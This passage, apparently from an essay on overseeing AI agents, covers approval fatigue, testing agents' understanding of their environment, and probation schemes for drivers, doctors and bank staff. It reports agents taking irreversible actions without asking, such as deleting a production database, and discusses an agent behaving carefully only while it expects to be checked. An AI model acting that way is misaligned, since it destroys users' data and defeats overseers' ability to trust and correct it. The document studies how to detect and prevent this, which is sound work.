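Other software learns to predict what a user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected decisions about sharing data from 205 people and trained a system that predicted them with 85.1% accuracy, rising to 94.4% when it answered only where it was confident. But the system predicts what people will choose, which may differ from what they would choose if they looked closely. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that a system should not treat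 it as a stable preference. Fifty quick approvals of an agent's actions are therefore weak evidence that it understands a database.

### Agents that ask too little and too much

Agents can also stop and ask on their own. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval before acting.

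Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents for complaints about how agents judge when to ask the user. They found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way the user had not expected. The agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking in 276 of these (4.2%), and had asked when it should have gone ahead in 81 (1.2%).

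The ratio of more than three to one is weak evidence of how often each failure happens, because people are more likely to post about a lost database than a needless question. When Mittal and colleagues showed scenarios to 73 experienced users, the failures those users had met most often were not the ones that dominated Reddit. The users' severity ratings are more useful. They rated needless questions 1.93 on a five-point scale, among the mildest of the 23 kinds of failure, but considered failing to ask both serious and hard to notice.

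This supports making a new agent ask too often at first, although users who find the questions trivial may stop reading them.

### Approval boards in software teams

Software organisations had this argument about human programmers long before AI agents. Many required a change advisory board, a committee outside the team, to approve each significant change to a live system. *Streamlining change approval*, by DORA, a research programme on how software teams perform, reports 2019 findings that outside approval slowed delivery. DORA found no evidence that a more formal process went with fewer failed changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

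DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. People far from the work may also not understand what a change will do. Some boards seem to have screened out few changes. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes that Britain's financial regulator examined from 2019, and at some firms the board had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021).

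These findings are weaker evidence against approval than they first appear. DORA counts speed as part of performance, so a slow process lowers the score almost by definition. Organisations often add approvals after things go wrong, so poor stability may cause heavy approval as well as result from it. A board that approves nearly everything may still improve the changes people submit, if expecting questions makes them prepare more carefully.

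DORA's alternative is review by a colleague on the same team, with automated tests to catch errors early. For an agent, the equivalent approver is whoever looks after the resource, such as the administrator who knows which application uses a volume. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the approver should not be someone who benefits from the output. These two requirements can conflict in a small company, where the person who knows the database is often the one waiting for the agent to finish.

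If every approval takes an hour, users will want the agent to request permission for a forty-step plan all at once, which makes a mistake in step 31 easy to overlook. An approver can reasonably accept the plan as a whole but still require a separate request for each irreversible step.

### Whether regulators should require approval

Anthropic advises policymakers not to prescribe particular forms of oversight yet. It argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the test should be whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue lends some support to its argument.

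In Singapore's framework, IMDA asks organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, for example before an agent permanently deletes data, sends communications or makes payments. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require the approver to write a justification. The framework recommends refusing by default if the approver is unreachable or the agent attempts something new that no policy covers.

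The two positions are closer than they seem. Singapore's framework is guidance, and it acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. Anthropic mainly objects to rules that cover every action, and a requirement limited to irreversible actions would affect very few of them.

Singapore has the better case on irreversible actions. The ability to intervene helps little when a single request can do the damage, unless something holds that request first. But a fixed list of action types would be too restrictive for customer-service agents, which send messages and change bookings all day. A regulator could avoid this by requiring a safeguard against permanent harm from new agents, while letting the owner choose approval, a delay or a tested way to restore what was lost.

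### Keeping approvals few enough to read

Reviewers have limited attention even when they aren't tired. People took a median of 33 seconds per decision with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt. The agent in the 90-day example makes about 1,000 tool calls a day, eight of them irreversible. At 33 seconds each, reading a request for every call would take over nine hours, while reading only the irreversible ones would take less than five minutes.

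*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource to use where it does the most good. In its example, a reviewer who gets five requests reads each one, while a reviewer who gets three hundred approves a harmful action hidden among the harmless ones. The owner can reduce the number of requests by letting reversible actions run, making more actions reversible, blocking what the agent should never do, and using a model to screen the rest. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* similarly puts an automated check before human review, so people see mainly the ambiguous cases.

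The owner then has to check whether people read the remaining requests. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers refuse or change an action and how quickly they respond, since few refusals and fast answers may mean rubber-stamping. But reviewers will also refuse very little if the agent is very reliable. A more direct test is to occasionally insert a harmless request with a known fault, such as deleting a dummy volume marked as in use by a live application. If the reviewer approves the request, the software doesn't carry it out and shows them what they missed. The owner can then use the measured catch rate, rather than a guess, to set the review threshold.

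## Testing whether an agent understands its environment

An owner can test an agent's understanding of its environment by asking it questions that somebody already knows the answers to, much as an owner might plant a faulty request to test a reviewer. These tests produce evidence before the agent has much of a track record, and they can cover dangerous actions it has never taken.

### What the agent needs to know

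For graduated friction, an environment model has five parts. The table shows what each would have meant for the volume at PocketOS.

| The agent must know | Question about the volume | Where the owner can find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exists | Does it serve staging, production or both? | The hosting platform's records |
| Who owns it | Who may agree to its deletion? | The person responsible for the account |
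| What depends on it | Which applications stop working without it? | Connection logs |
| What each action changes | Is deletion immediate, and do the backups go too? | A trial on a dummy volume |
| What can be restored | How old is the newest backup that Crane can restore himself? | A trial restore |

A generally competent model starts with only some of this knowledge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how computer systems respond. The model correctly predicted that one change to Postfix, a mail server, would not work, because Postfix rejects unknown recipients before it determines where to route their mail. Training raised its prediction accuracy on command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%. Postfix follows that rule at every company, but an agent could not have learned from any public source which volume held PocketOS's customer records.

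Success at tasks is also weak evidence that an agent understands its environment. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level depended on the real rule, and the model never recovered. Similarly, an agent at a company could close support tickets for a month while misunderstanding what one of its commands does.

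Business software can hide such errors for longer. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, which companies use to manage equipment and staff requests, with 55 automatic workflows running in the background. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee, who now has more than three items. This triggers one workflow that lowers the employee's security clearance, and then a second that takes away any item that needs the old clearance. The agent sees only that its assignment succeeded. When agents could also see a log of every database change, their success rate rose up to sevenfold. Gupta and colleagues note that such logs are often costly, slow or restricted in real companies. An owner can still use them to grade the agent's answers.

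### Mapping the system without changing it

In the first test, the agent explores with credentials that can read but not change anything. It lists every resource, along with the resource's owner, the applications that depend on it and its newest usable backup. The environment's owner compares this list with an inventory from the hosting platform. If the platform has 40 volumes and the agent lists 38, of which 36 are right in every detail, the agent has correctly described 90% of the volumes, and about 95% of its entries are correct. Which entries are wrong matters more than either percentage. Overlooking four scratch volumes would do little harm, but an agent that labels a production volume as staging should fail regardless of its percentages.

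The inventory can also be wrong. Crane could not have graded a question about his token's permissions, because he did not know the answer. When the two lists disagree, somebody should check the system itself before blaming the agent.

A full description of a large system will not fit in a model's context window. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a fixed summary may omit the facts that determine what happens next. The test should therefore let the agent look things up, as it would at work. An agent that checks a volume's connections before answering is safer than one that answers from memory, even if both are right.

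### Forecasts and dry runs

Next, the agent makes reversible changes and forecasts the effects of each one. A useful forecast lists the records that will change, rules out any other changes, and includes a probability that all of this is right. Software outside the agent saves the forecast before the action runs, then compares it with the platform's log.

An agent's impression of what its action did is not reliable enough to test whether it understands its environment. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) distinguishes between an action, its actual effect and what the agent observes, because a reply can be inconclusive whether or not the change happened. For example, a payment may go through even though the request times out, and an agent that assumes it failed may send it again and pay twice.

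The comparison also has to continue for some time after the action. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how a service will respond after someone changes one of its rules. In one scenario, the change affects only six of the next 40 calls. The service rejects three of them, and the other three get different responses only because those rejections left the service's counters at different values. A check made immediately after the change would have found nothing wrong.

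The form of a forecast can slightly affect its accuracy. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts the outcome of machine-learning programs before they run. Asking for details such as the type of error in separate fields raised agreement with the real output from 59.4% to 62.8%. *MLE-World* also calculates confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to each kind of outcome, so the model does not have to state a number. The owner should decide which actions need forecasts, since an agent that chose them itself could score well by picking easy ones.

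In a dry run, the agent tries an action on a copy of the system, or uses a preview mode that lists the changes without making them. The owner can compare the agent's forecast with the dry run to test the agent's understanding, but also needs to compare the dry run with the later real result to check that the copy behaves like the real system. For example, deleting the table of rental prices from a copy causes no trouble, because no travel site reads the copy. An agent that had forecast no trouble would appear to be right, and the owner would learn of the mistake only when the real sites lost their prices.

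A language model can stand in for the copy. *Gecko* (2026) simulates an agent's tool calls and tracks the resulting state, so that the agent can correct its calls before making them. This helps catch mistakes but is poor evidence that a deletion is safe. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested plans for multiplayer games, first inside a language model and then in the real game engine. When the other players' moves were unknown, the plans appeared more successful in the model than they were in the real engine. Considering more options raised the predicted gain but not the real one, because the agent tended to choose plans that the model overrated.

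Agents may not use a simulator well either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), the more agents consulted a simulator, the less often they succeeded. They may have consulted it more on harder tasks, but the result gives an owner no reason to assume that access to a simulator makes an agent careful.

### Planted questions

Ordinary work seldom requires an agent to say what would stop working if a particular volume were deleted, so the owner has to ask. Asking that question would have saved PocketOS's database. To test the agent, the owner can create two dummy volumes with the same name, connect a test application to one of them, and ask what would stop working if each were deleted. The owner should also ask some questions that have no recorded answer, to which the agent should reply that it does not know and would ask the administrator.

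*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two measures that suggest how to write good test questions. One checks whether a model treats two routes to the same situation alike, and the other whether it tells different situations apart. An agent should therefore give the same answer about a volume whether the question identifies it by name, number or the application that uses it, but different answers about two volumes that share a name.

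Software can grade an agent's answers about its tools without a person or another model to judge them. Kovalenko and Redchych label each tool by whether it only computes, reads, makes a correctable change or makes a permanent one, and by whether repeating a call has any further effect. An owner with such labels could hide them from the agent, ask it to classify each tool, and compare its answers with the labels. The answers about repeated calls would show whether the agent might pay twice because it doesn't realize that repeating a call sends a second payment.

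### Working beside a person

In shadow operation, the agent receives the same requests and information as an administrator but cannot act. Before seeing the administrator's choice, it records what it would do and what it expects to happen. This tests the agent on real irreversible actions without adding risk. It also shows whether the agent would have gone beyond the request, which asking it factual questions does not.

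The agent should then forecast the result of the administrator's chosen action, because only that forecast can be checked against what actually happens. If the agent would have deleted a volume that the administrator kept, nobody finds out what the deletion would have done, so a person has to judge the proposed deletion.

Shadowing takes little extra work only when someone is already doing the job. Shadowing an administrator who takes eight irreversible actions a day, as the agent does in the 90-day example, would produce 176 forecasts in 22 days. But if 170 of those actions are emails and none is a volume deletion, the owner still knows nothing about how the agent would handle a volume.

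### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a standard way to grade probabilities. For $N$ forecasts it is

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability that forecast $i$ is right, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an agent always says 95% and is right 90% of the time. Its score is

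$$0.9\times 0.05^2+0.1\times 0.95^2=0.0925.$$

An agent that is right equally often but says 90% scores 0.0900. The scores barely differ, although the first agent admits to only half of its true error rate. An agent that is right a share $q$ of the time and always states $p$ has an expected score of

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2,$$

so false confidence enters only as a square, and small gaps almost disappear.

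Small gaps between claimed and true error rates matter for irreversible actions, because the review threshold in the 90-day example is an error rate of only 0.44%. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time but claims 0.2% has an expected Brier score of 0.00996, while an equally accurate agent that claims 1% scores 0.00990. An owner who believed the first agent's claim would stop reviewing its actions, although its true error rate is more than twice the threshold. The logarithmic score is $-\ln p$ when a forecast is right and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is wrong. It separates these two agents by about 15%, compared with 0.6% for the Brier score, so it is better suited to rare errors, though a single wrong forecast made with near certainty can dominate the total.

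Averaging also mixes actions that have little to do with each other. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 forecasts, each with 99% confidence. It is right on 99% of the 992 reversible actions but wrong on two of the eight irreversible ones. Its Brier score is 0.0118, about the same as if it were wrong 1.2% of the time on both kinds of action. On the irreversible actions alone, its score is 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 50% every time.

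The owner should score the agent's forecasts separately for each kind of action and resource, and compare its stated confidence with how often it is wrong. An agent that makes 200 forecasts with 99% confidence should get about two wrong. If it gets nine wrong, it is overconfident.

A score also needs a baseline for comparison. On many systems, a forecaster who always predicted that the command would succeed and nothing else would change might be right 99% of the time, and would score 0.0099 by giving that prediction a 99% probability each time. An agent with the same score has not shown that it knows anything about the system.

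### Whether agents have usable models

In theory, an agent that does well enough at varied tasks must have a model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for an agent that can pursue sequences of up to $n$ goals, with at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible chance of success. Their method offers the agent choices between two goals and observes which it pursues. From enough choices, it recovers an estimate of any transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

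$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $n$ is 50 and $\delta$ is 0.04, the error for an event with a 50% chance is at most about 10 percentage points. For an event with a 1% chance, it is at most about 2 points, which is twice the chance. The theorem therefore does not rule out the confident agent in the earlier example, which put a 1% danger at 0.01%. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover permanent mistakes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

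Vafa and colleagues showed that a language model can predict well without an accurate map of its environment. They trained language models on directions from Manhattan taxi rides. Nearly 100% of the models' predicted turns were legal, and one model found the shortest route 97% of the time. But a map reconstructed from a model's directions contained streets with impossible orientations. When random detours replaced 1% of turns, the shortest-route model's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. These models were tiny by current standards, so the result is more a warning about testing understanding through prediction accuracy than a finding about today's agents.

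*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, which makes such failures easier to see. An agent first explores without any goal or reward, then faces a task that depends on what it has learned. It may have to fill in a hidden part of a scene, reach a target arrangement, or spot when a rule changes. The researchers ran 129 such tasks in 43 small grid worlds with 517 people and five models. The human benchmark, set at the 80th-percentile score on each problem, was higher than the scores of all five models.

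The models date from 2025, so that ranking is probably obsolete, but the difference in method between people and models is still instructive. People restarted at least once in every world and often repeated the same moves afterwards, which is a good way to test a guess. Claude 4 Sonnet did not restart at all in 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also tended to keep the rules they had learned even after noticing evidence against them. An owner can test for this by moving a dummy application from one volume to another and checking whether the agent's next forecast reflects the move.

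Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has been much faster. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that the best models scored below 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model wrote the rules of each game as compact logical statements and used them to plan.

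These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that with the standard set-up, which keeps only the notes a model writes, it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect from retaining GPT-5.6's reasoning and condensing long histories. An owner should therefore test the whole agent, including its memory, and retest it if the memory settings change.

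Some systems also make the agent's model of its environment readable. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against every move so far, and use it to plan. If an agent wrote such a program for a database, the owner could look for a rule about backups before the agent deleted anything.

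The games still differ from a company's systems in that nothing changes between the player's moves, and some games have an undo button. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of a human's number of actions to the agent's, so an agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs ten gets 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* treats fewer actions as lower exposure to hazards, but an agent can make a disastrous deletion in one action and would need several more to run the checks that prevent it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games with its reasoning preserved, but got only about half of the GlobeBench predictions described earlier fully right.

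### From common actions to rare ones

Most of an agent's forecasts will be about common, reversible actions, and accuracy on those may not carry over to rare, irreversible ones. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect Four on a grid 1,000 rows high, where the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A program that knows nothing about the board and chooses columns at random will still make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because it can't make an illegal one until a column is full.

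Rare actions also depend on facts that routine edits never reveal, such as the age of the newest backup. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* found that language models misjudge the effects of actions that nobody took in the recorded games. An agent's record will likewise contain few volume deletions, because they are irreversible.

Testers can have an agent repeat rare actions many times in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where deletion does no harm. An agent could make 200 deletions there in an afternoon, many more than it would make in a month of live work. But the test misses whatever the copy leaves out, such as outside customers, other agents or the platform's real backup rules. Dummy resources inside the live account can fill some of these gaps. For example, deleting an empty dummy volume through Railway's real API, using a token that could not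 touch any other volume, would have shown whether the deletion took effect at once.

Another reply is to choose test cases by how dangerous they are rather than how often they occur. If a backup is out of date in one of every 50 irreversible actions, an agent taking eight such actions a day will meet that situation about once a week, but a test can include it every day. The owner can list the irreversible actions and the conditions that make each one dangerous, then test the combinations. Vafa and colleagues' results give this some support. A model trained on random walks through Manhattan, which included many unusual routes, still produced valid journeys 97% of the time when half the turns were random detours. But its map also contained impossible streets, so broad practice had made the model more robust without making its map correct. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative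 Model* (2026) goes further by using adversarial sequences, chosen to expose a model's errors.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find dangers that nobody has thought to list. An agent predicts the change that each of its actions will cause. When something later contradicts its understanding of the system, a second agent proposes a hidden rule that would explain the surprise and tests it in a fresh environment. The second agent then accepts the rule, revises it or leaves it unresolved. On World of Workflows, the method raised the rate of tasks completed without breaking a policy by 5 to 15 percentage points over the best competing method. However, it can only look for a rule after a surprise, and the first surprise from a permanent action may be the loss itself. The fresh environment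 must also have the same hidden rules as the real one.

The remaining reply is to accept that tests will miss some cases and have the agent ask for help in unfamiliar states, as the learning agents described earlier do. Some models in WorldTest kept to their old rules despite contrary evidence, which is a reason to have the platform, rather than the agent, decide what counts as unfamiliar. The platform can also require approval after any wrong forecast about a related reversible action, since such an error is an early sign that the agent has misunderstood something.

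Software can also check an action's assumptions one by one. *StateMirror* (2026) blocks commands that refer to things that do not exist, such as a missing test file. In 78 of 79 cases, the coding agent then produced a replacement. That check would have allowed the deletion at PocketOS, because the volume existed. The software would have needed to check that no live application used the volume, and an owner has to write such checks separately for each kind of irreversible action.

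## Probation for drivers, doctors and employees

Some dangers of a new agent will appear only once it is at work, however well its owner tests it. Licensing authorities, hospitals and employers have the same problem with people, so many restrict what a newcomer may do at first and ease the limits later. Researchers have measured the results for new drivers, junior doctors and bank staff, and their findings bear on whether such schemes prevent harm or only postpone it.

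### New drivers

Under graduated driver licensing, a teenager in the United States first drives with a supervisor. In the next stage they may drive alone, but the state bars them from driving late at night, carrying several young passengers, or both. A full licence ends the restrictions. According to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011), all 50 states adopted such laws between 1996 and 2011.

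Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, compared fatal crashes across all US states from 1986 to 2007. They counted a programme as strong if it restricted both night driving and passengers, and compared strong programmes with having no programme.

| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Difference under strong programmes | 95% confidence interval |
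|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 28.2 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | 36.9 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | 46.2 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | 44.0 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16 to 19 | | −3% | −8% to +3% |

Applied to the rates in the table, these differences imply that among 100,000 teenagers followed from 16 to 19, about 11 fewer would be drivers in fatal crashes at 16 and 17, and about 8 more at 18 and 19. These estimates are rough, because the changes at 17 and 19 could be due to chance, but they suggest that much of the benefit at 16 may disappear two years later. Studies that stop at 17 cannot detect this. One of them, *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, found 30% lower fatal crash rates under good laws than under poor ones.

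Masten and colleagues did not explain the rise at 18. The limits may have deprived teenagers of practice, so that they made their beginners' mistakes later. Some teenagers may also have avoided the scheme. Most states apply it only to people under 18, so those who wait start driving with no restrictions. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* reports that some experts have suggested teenagers are waiting until they turn 18 to escape the scheme. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Older Novice Driver Crashes in New Jersey* (2017) estimates that one driver in three gets a first licence at 18 or later.

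Evidence from Ohio fits the second explanation. There, applicants under 18 must take 24 hours of classes and eight hours of professional driving lessons, practise for 50 hours and hold a learner's permit for six months. Applicants aged 18 can skip all of this. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) followed people who first took the driving test in 2018. Those who got their licence at 16 had 129.7 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year, and those who got it at 18 had 179.9, the highest rate of any age under 25.

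Part of that gap comes from differences between people who get licensed at 16 and those who wait until 18. Drivers from poorer areas crashed more often, and 38% of the 18-year-olds failed their first driving test, compared with 22% of the 16-year-olds. After Walshe and colleagues adjusted for local income and education, time with a permit and test results, the 16-year-olds' crash rate was still 19% lower. But they did not measure how far anyone drove, and restrictions still kept 16-year-olds off the road at risky times. New drivers aged 21 to 24, who were also exempt, crashed about as rarely as the 16-year-olds, so exemption cannot fully explain the gap.

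A narrower Australian rule gives a better test of whether limits postpone risk. In July 2007 New South Wales banned first-year drivers under 25 from carrying more than one passenger under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Crashes with several passengers at those hours had made up 2.8% of first-year drivers' crashes but 18.3% of their deaths. Moore and Morris (2021), in *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers*, compared these night-time crashes with daytime crashes, which the rule did not affect. The targeted crashes fell by 57%, and the hospitalisations and deaths they caused fell by 58%.

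These drivers still had fewer night crashes with several passengers in their second and third years, after the ban had ended. If it had merely delayed learning, they should have done worse by then, but Moore and Morris found no sign that it had held back their skills. They attribute the lasting fall to less of this kind of driving. Teenagers who had never got used to driving a car full of friends home at 2 a.m. apparently did it less once they were allowed to. This is good evidence that a narrow limit need not postpone risk, but it is weak evidence about broad limits. In the American research that Moore and Morris review, the gains came mainly from fewer teenagers having licences, and stopped when the restrictions did.

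The Australian rule resembles friction on irreversible actions because both target a small share of activity that carries a large share of the risk. The lesson carries over only if the agent can learn what it needs from the work it is still allowed to do. A driver learns most of the skills for driving at midnight by driving alone at noon, but an agent may learn little about its dangerous actions from routine work. It therefore also needs an equivalent of supervised driving, such as rehearsals on a copy of its environment.

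The scheme must also start whenever an agent is new to a system, however long it has worked elsewhere. An agent that has run a company's website for a year is still a beginner on the company's payroll database. If the owner exempts "established" agents, that beginner will skip probation, like an Ohio driver who waited until 18 to get a license.

### Junior doctors

American hospitals rely more on individual judgement when easing limits. Residents (junior doctors) start under direct supervision by an attending (a senior physician) and move to indirect supervision as they earn trust. *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision* notes that the right level of supervision is subjective, and that in surveys residents tend to want less than attendings want to give.

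Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, made this practice more exact by dividing a doctor's work into separate activities. A hospital can then trust a resident to admit patients alone but not yet to perform a certain procedure. A common scale for each activity has five levels, shown here with possible equivalents for an agent that deletes storage volumes.

| The trainee | The agent |
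|---|---|
| Watches | Records what it would delete, without access |
| Acts with a supervisor present | Needs approval for each deletion |
| Acts with a supervisor within call | Deletes after a delay, with an alert to the administrator |
| Acts alone | Deletes at once, and the owner checks a sample later |
| Supervises others | Reviews other agents' deletions |

This appeals to an owner because trust earned in one activity does not extend to the others. After a month of good work on support tickets, the agent would still be in the top row for volumes. The owner could also make one of the rows a ceiling on the agent's authority.

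Finn, Metlay, Chang and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of extra supervision in a nine-month randomised trial on a general medical ward, reported in *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision*. Each of the 22 attendings worked under two arrangements, in random order. In one, the attending joined the residents' work rounds for patients already on the ward. In the other, the attending stayed available but did not join. The trial covered 1,259 patients.

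Residents' teams made 91.1 errors per 1,000 patient-days when the attending, their supervising doctor, joined rounds and 107.6 when the attending did not, a 15% reduction that could easily have arisen by chance. The attending's presence more clearly affected how residents behaved and felt. Interns, the most junior doctors, spoke for 55 minutes with the attending there and 64 minutes otherwise. Among the more senior residents, 58% felt autonomous with the attending there, compared with 97% otherwise. All the attendings rated the quality of care highly when they had joined rounds, compared with 80% when they had not, so closer supervision raised their opinion of the care more clearly than it reduced errors.

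Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarised the trial, concluded that an attending's presence on rounds does not improve safety. That is too strong, because the result is also compatible with a worthwhile reduction in errors. Ciarkowski rightly cautions that the trial took place at a single centre that emphasised residents' autonomy. The trial also compared more supervision with less, and nobody worked unsupervised. It did not follow the interns for long enough to show whether speaking less made them worse doctors.

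The 90-day example shows why a second layer of supervision may add so little. One reviewer already cuts the new agent's error rate from 2% to 0.2%. If a second reviewer caught 15% of the remaining mistakes, and each mistake cost \$5,000, the second review would save \$1.50 per action and cost \$20. The money would do more good at the start of the agent's work or on its most dangerous actions. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* offers some support for concentrating on the start. It identifies the beginning of the academic year, when new doctors arrive, and residents' progress through training as the most promising places to improve outcomes.

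Trusting people task by task works because their competence is fairly stable. A resident who can safely insert a catheter on Monday can do it on Tuesday. An agent's competence can change overnight if its owner switches to a newer model, shortens its instructions or gives it another tool. Entrustment would carry over only if each level of trust applied to one particular set-up, and if somebody noticed when the set-up changed. (What should happen then is a matter for the rules on restoring friction.)

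Residents also explain their decisions on rounds, so an attending can often tell whether a correct choice came from understanding or luck. An agent's explanations are weaker evidence of understanding, so its owner would have to rely instead on checking the agent's forecasts against what happened.

### Bank employees

Doctors and drivers mostly want to avoid accidents. An employee on probation has a further reason to behave well, the risk of dismissal, which may vanish when probation ends. In *Absenteeism and employment protection*, Ichino and Riphahn (2004) studied 858 people who joined a large Italian bank between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could dismiss them at will for the first three months, after which Italian law made dismissal very difficult.

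New employees missed 0.68% of their working time through illness during probation and 1.50% afterwards. Over a working year of 240 days, that is 1.6 days compared with 3.6. The result held when Ichino and Riphahn controlled for the season, the employee's background and the branch.

Absence could also rise with longer service, since people learn how much of it their colleagues tolerate. In the journal version, *The effect of employment protection on worker effort*, Ichino and Riphahn argue that such learning would produce a gradual rise, whereas absence jumped when protection began. They add that the increase held particularly for men.

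Their explanation is a simple trade-off. Let $a$ be the amount of absence and $C(a)$ the chance that it would get an unprotected worker fired. $V^E$ and $V^U$ are the values of having the job and of being unemployed, and $p$ is the strength of legal protection, from 0 to 1. If one more unit of absence is worth 1 to the worker, they will increase their absence until

$$(1-p)\,C'(a)\,(V^E-V^U)=1.$$

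The left side is the expected cost of a little more absence. It shrinks as $p$ rises, so the worker is absent more. When $p$ reaches 1, the cost is zero and nothing in the model limits absence.

The jump could have causes other than laziness. Some employees may have come to work ill during probation, which Ichino and Riphahn point out can infect colleagues and make the illness worse. They also suspect that people can hold down their absences more easily for three months than for years. Whatever the cause, a manager who based a forecast on the first 12 weeks would have expected less than half the absence that followed.

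An AI agent has no salary to lose, and the bank's result would not apply to honest mistakes. An agent that does not know a command wipes the shadow database will run it whether or not it is on probation. But an agent might make a backup before each deletion, or leave stray credentials alone, only while it expects somebody to check. For that to happen, the agent must be able to tell when probation has ended and must have learned, in training or on the job, to act differently afterward. It can easily tell if its instructions say that approval is no longer necessary. It could plausibly have learned to act differently, since Claude Mythos 5's reasoning in the incidents described earlier included a belief about whether its surroundings were real.

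An owner can make the periods harder to tell apart by keeping some unannounced checks, which in the formula means never letting $p$ reach 1. The bank study also suggests looking for the problem by logging the same things after probation and comparing the weeks before and after it ends. New kinds of work might explain a slow change, but they would not easily explain a sudden drop in the number of backups on the day approvals stop.

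### The theory of starting small

Economists have asked whether giving a new partner small responsibilities first can expose one who intends to cheat. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), two partners who are unsure of each other jointly choose the stakes of their relationship, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. The stakes begin low and rise. *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that trustworthy partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

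*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyzes a version in which only one side doubts the other, which is closer to the case of an owner and an agent. Each period, the owner sets the stakes $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the partner cooperates, both earn $\alpha$. If the partner betrays, it takes $\alpha x$, the owner loses $\alpha c$ and the relationship ends. Only the partner knows $x$, its temptation to cheat. A reward one period later is worth $\delta$ times as much as one today, so cooperating forever at full stakes is worth $1/(1-\delta)$. A partner whose $x$ exceeds that value will eventually betray.

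The owner would like this to happen while the stakes are low. A partner that can betray now for $\alpha_k x$ or cooperate once and betray next period will do it now only if

$$\alpha_k x\ \ge\ \alpha_k+\delta\,\alpha_{k+1}x,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{\alpha_{k+1}}{\alpha_k}\ \le\ \frac{x-1}{\delta x}.$$

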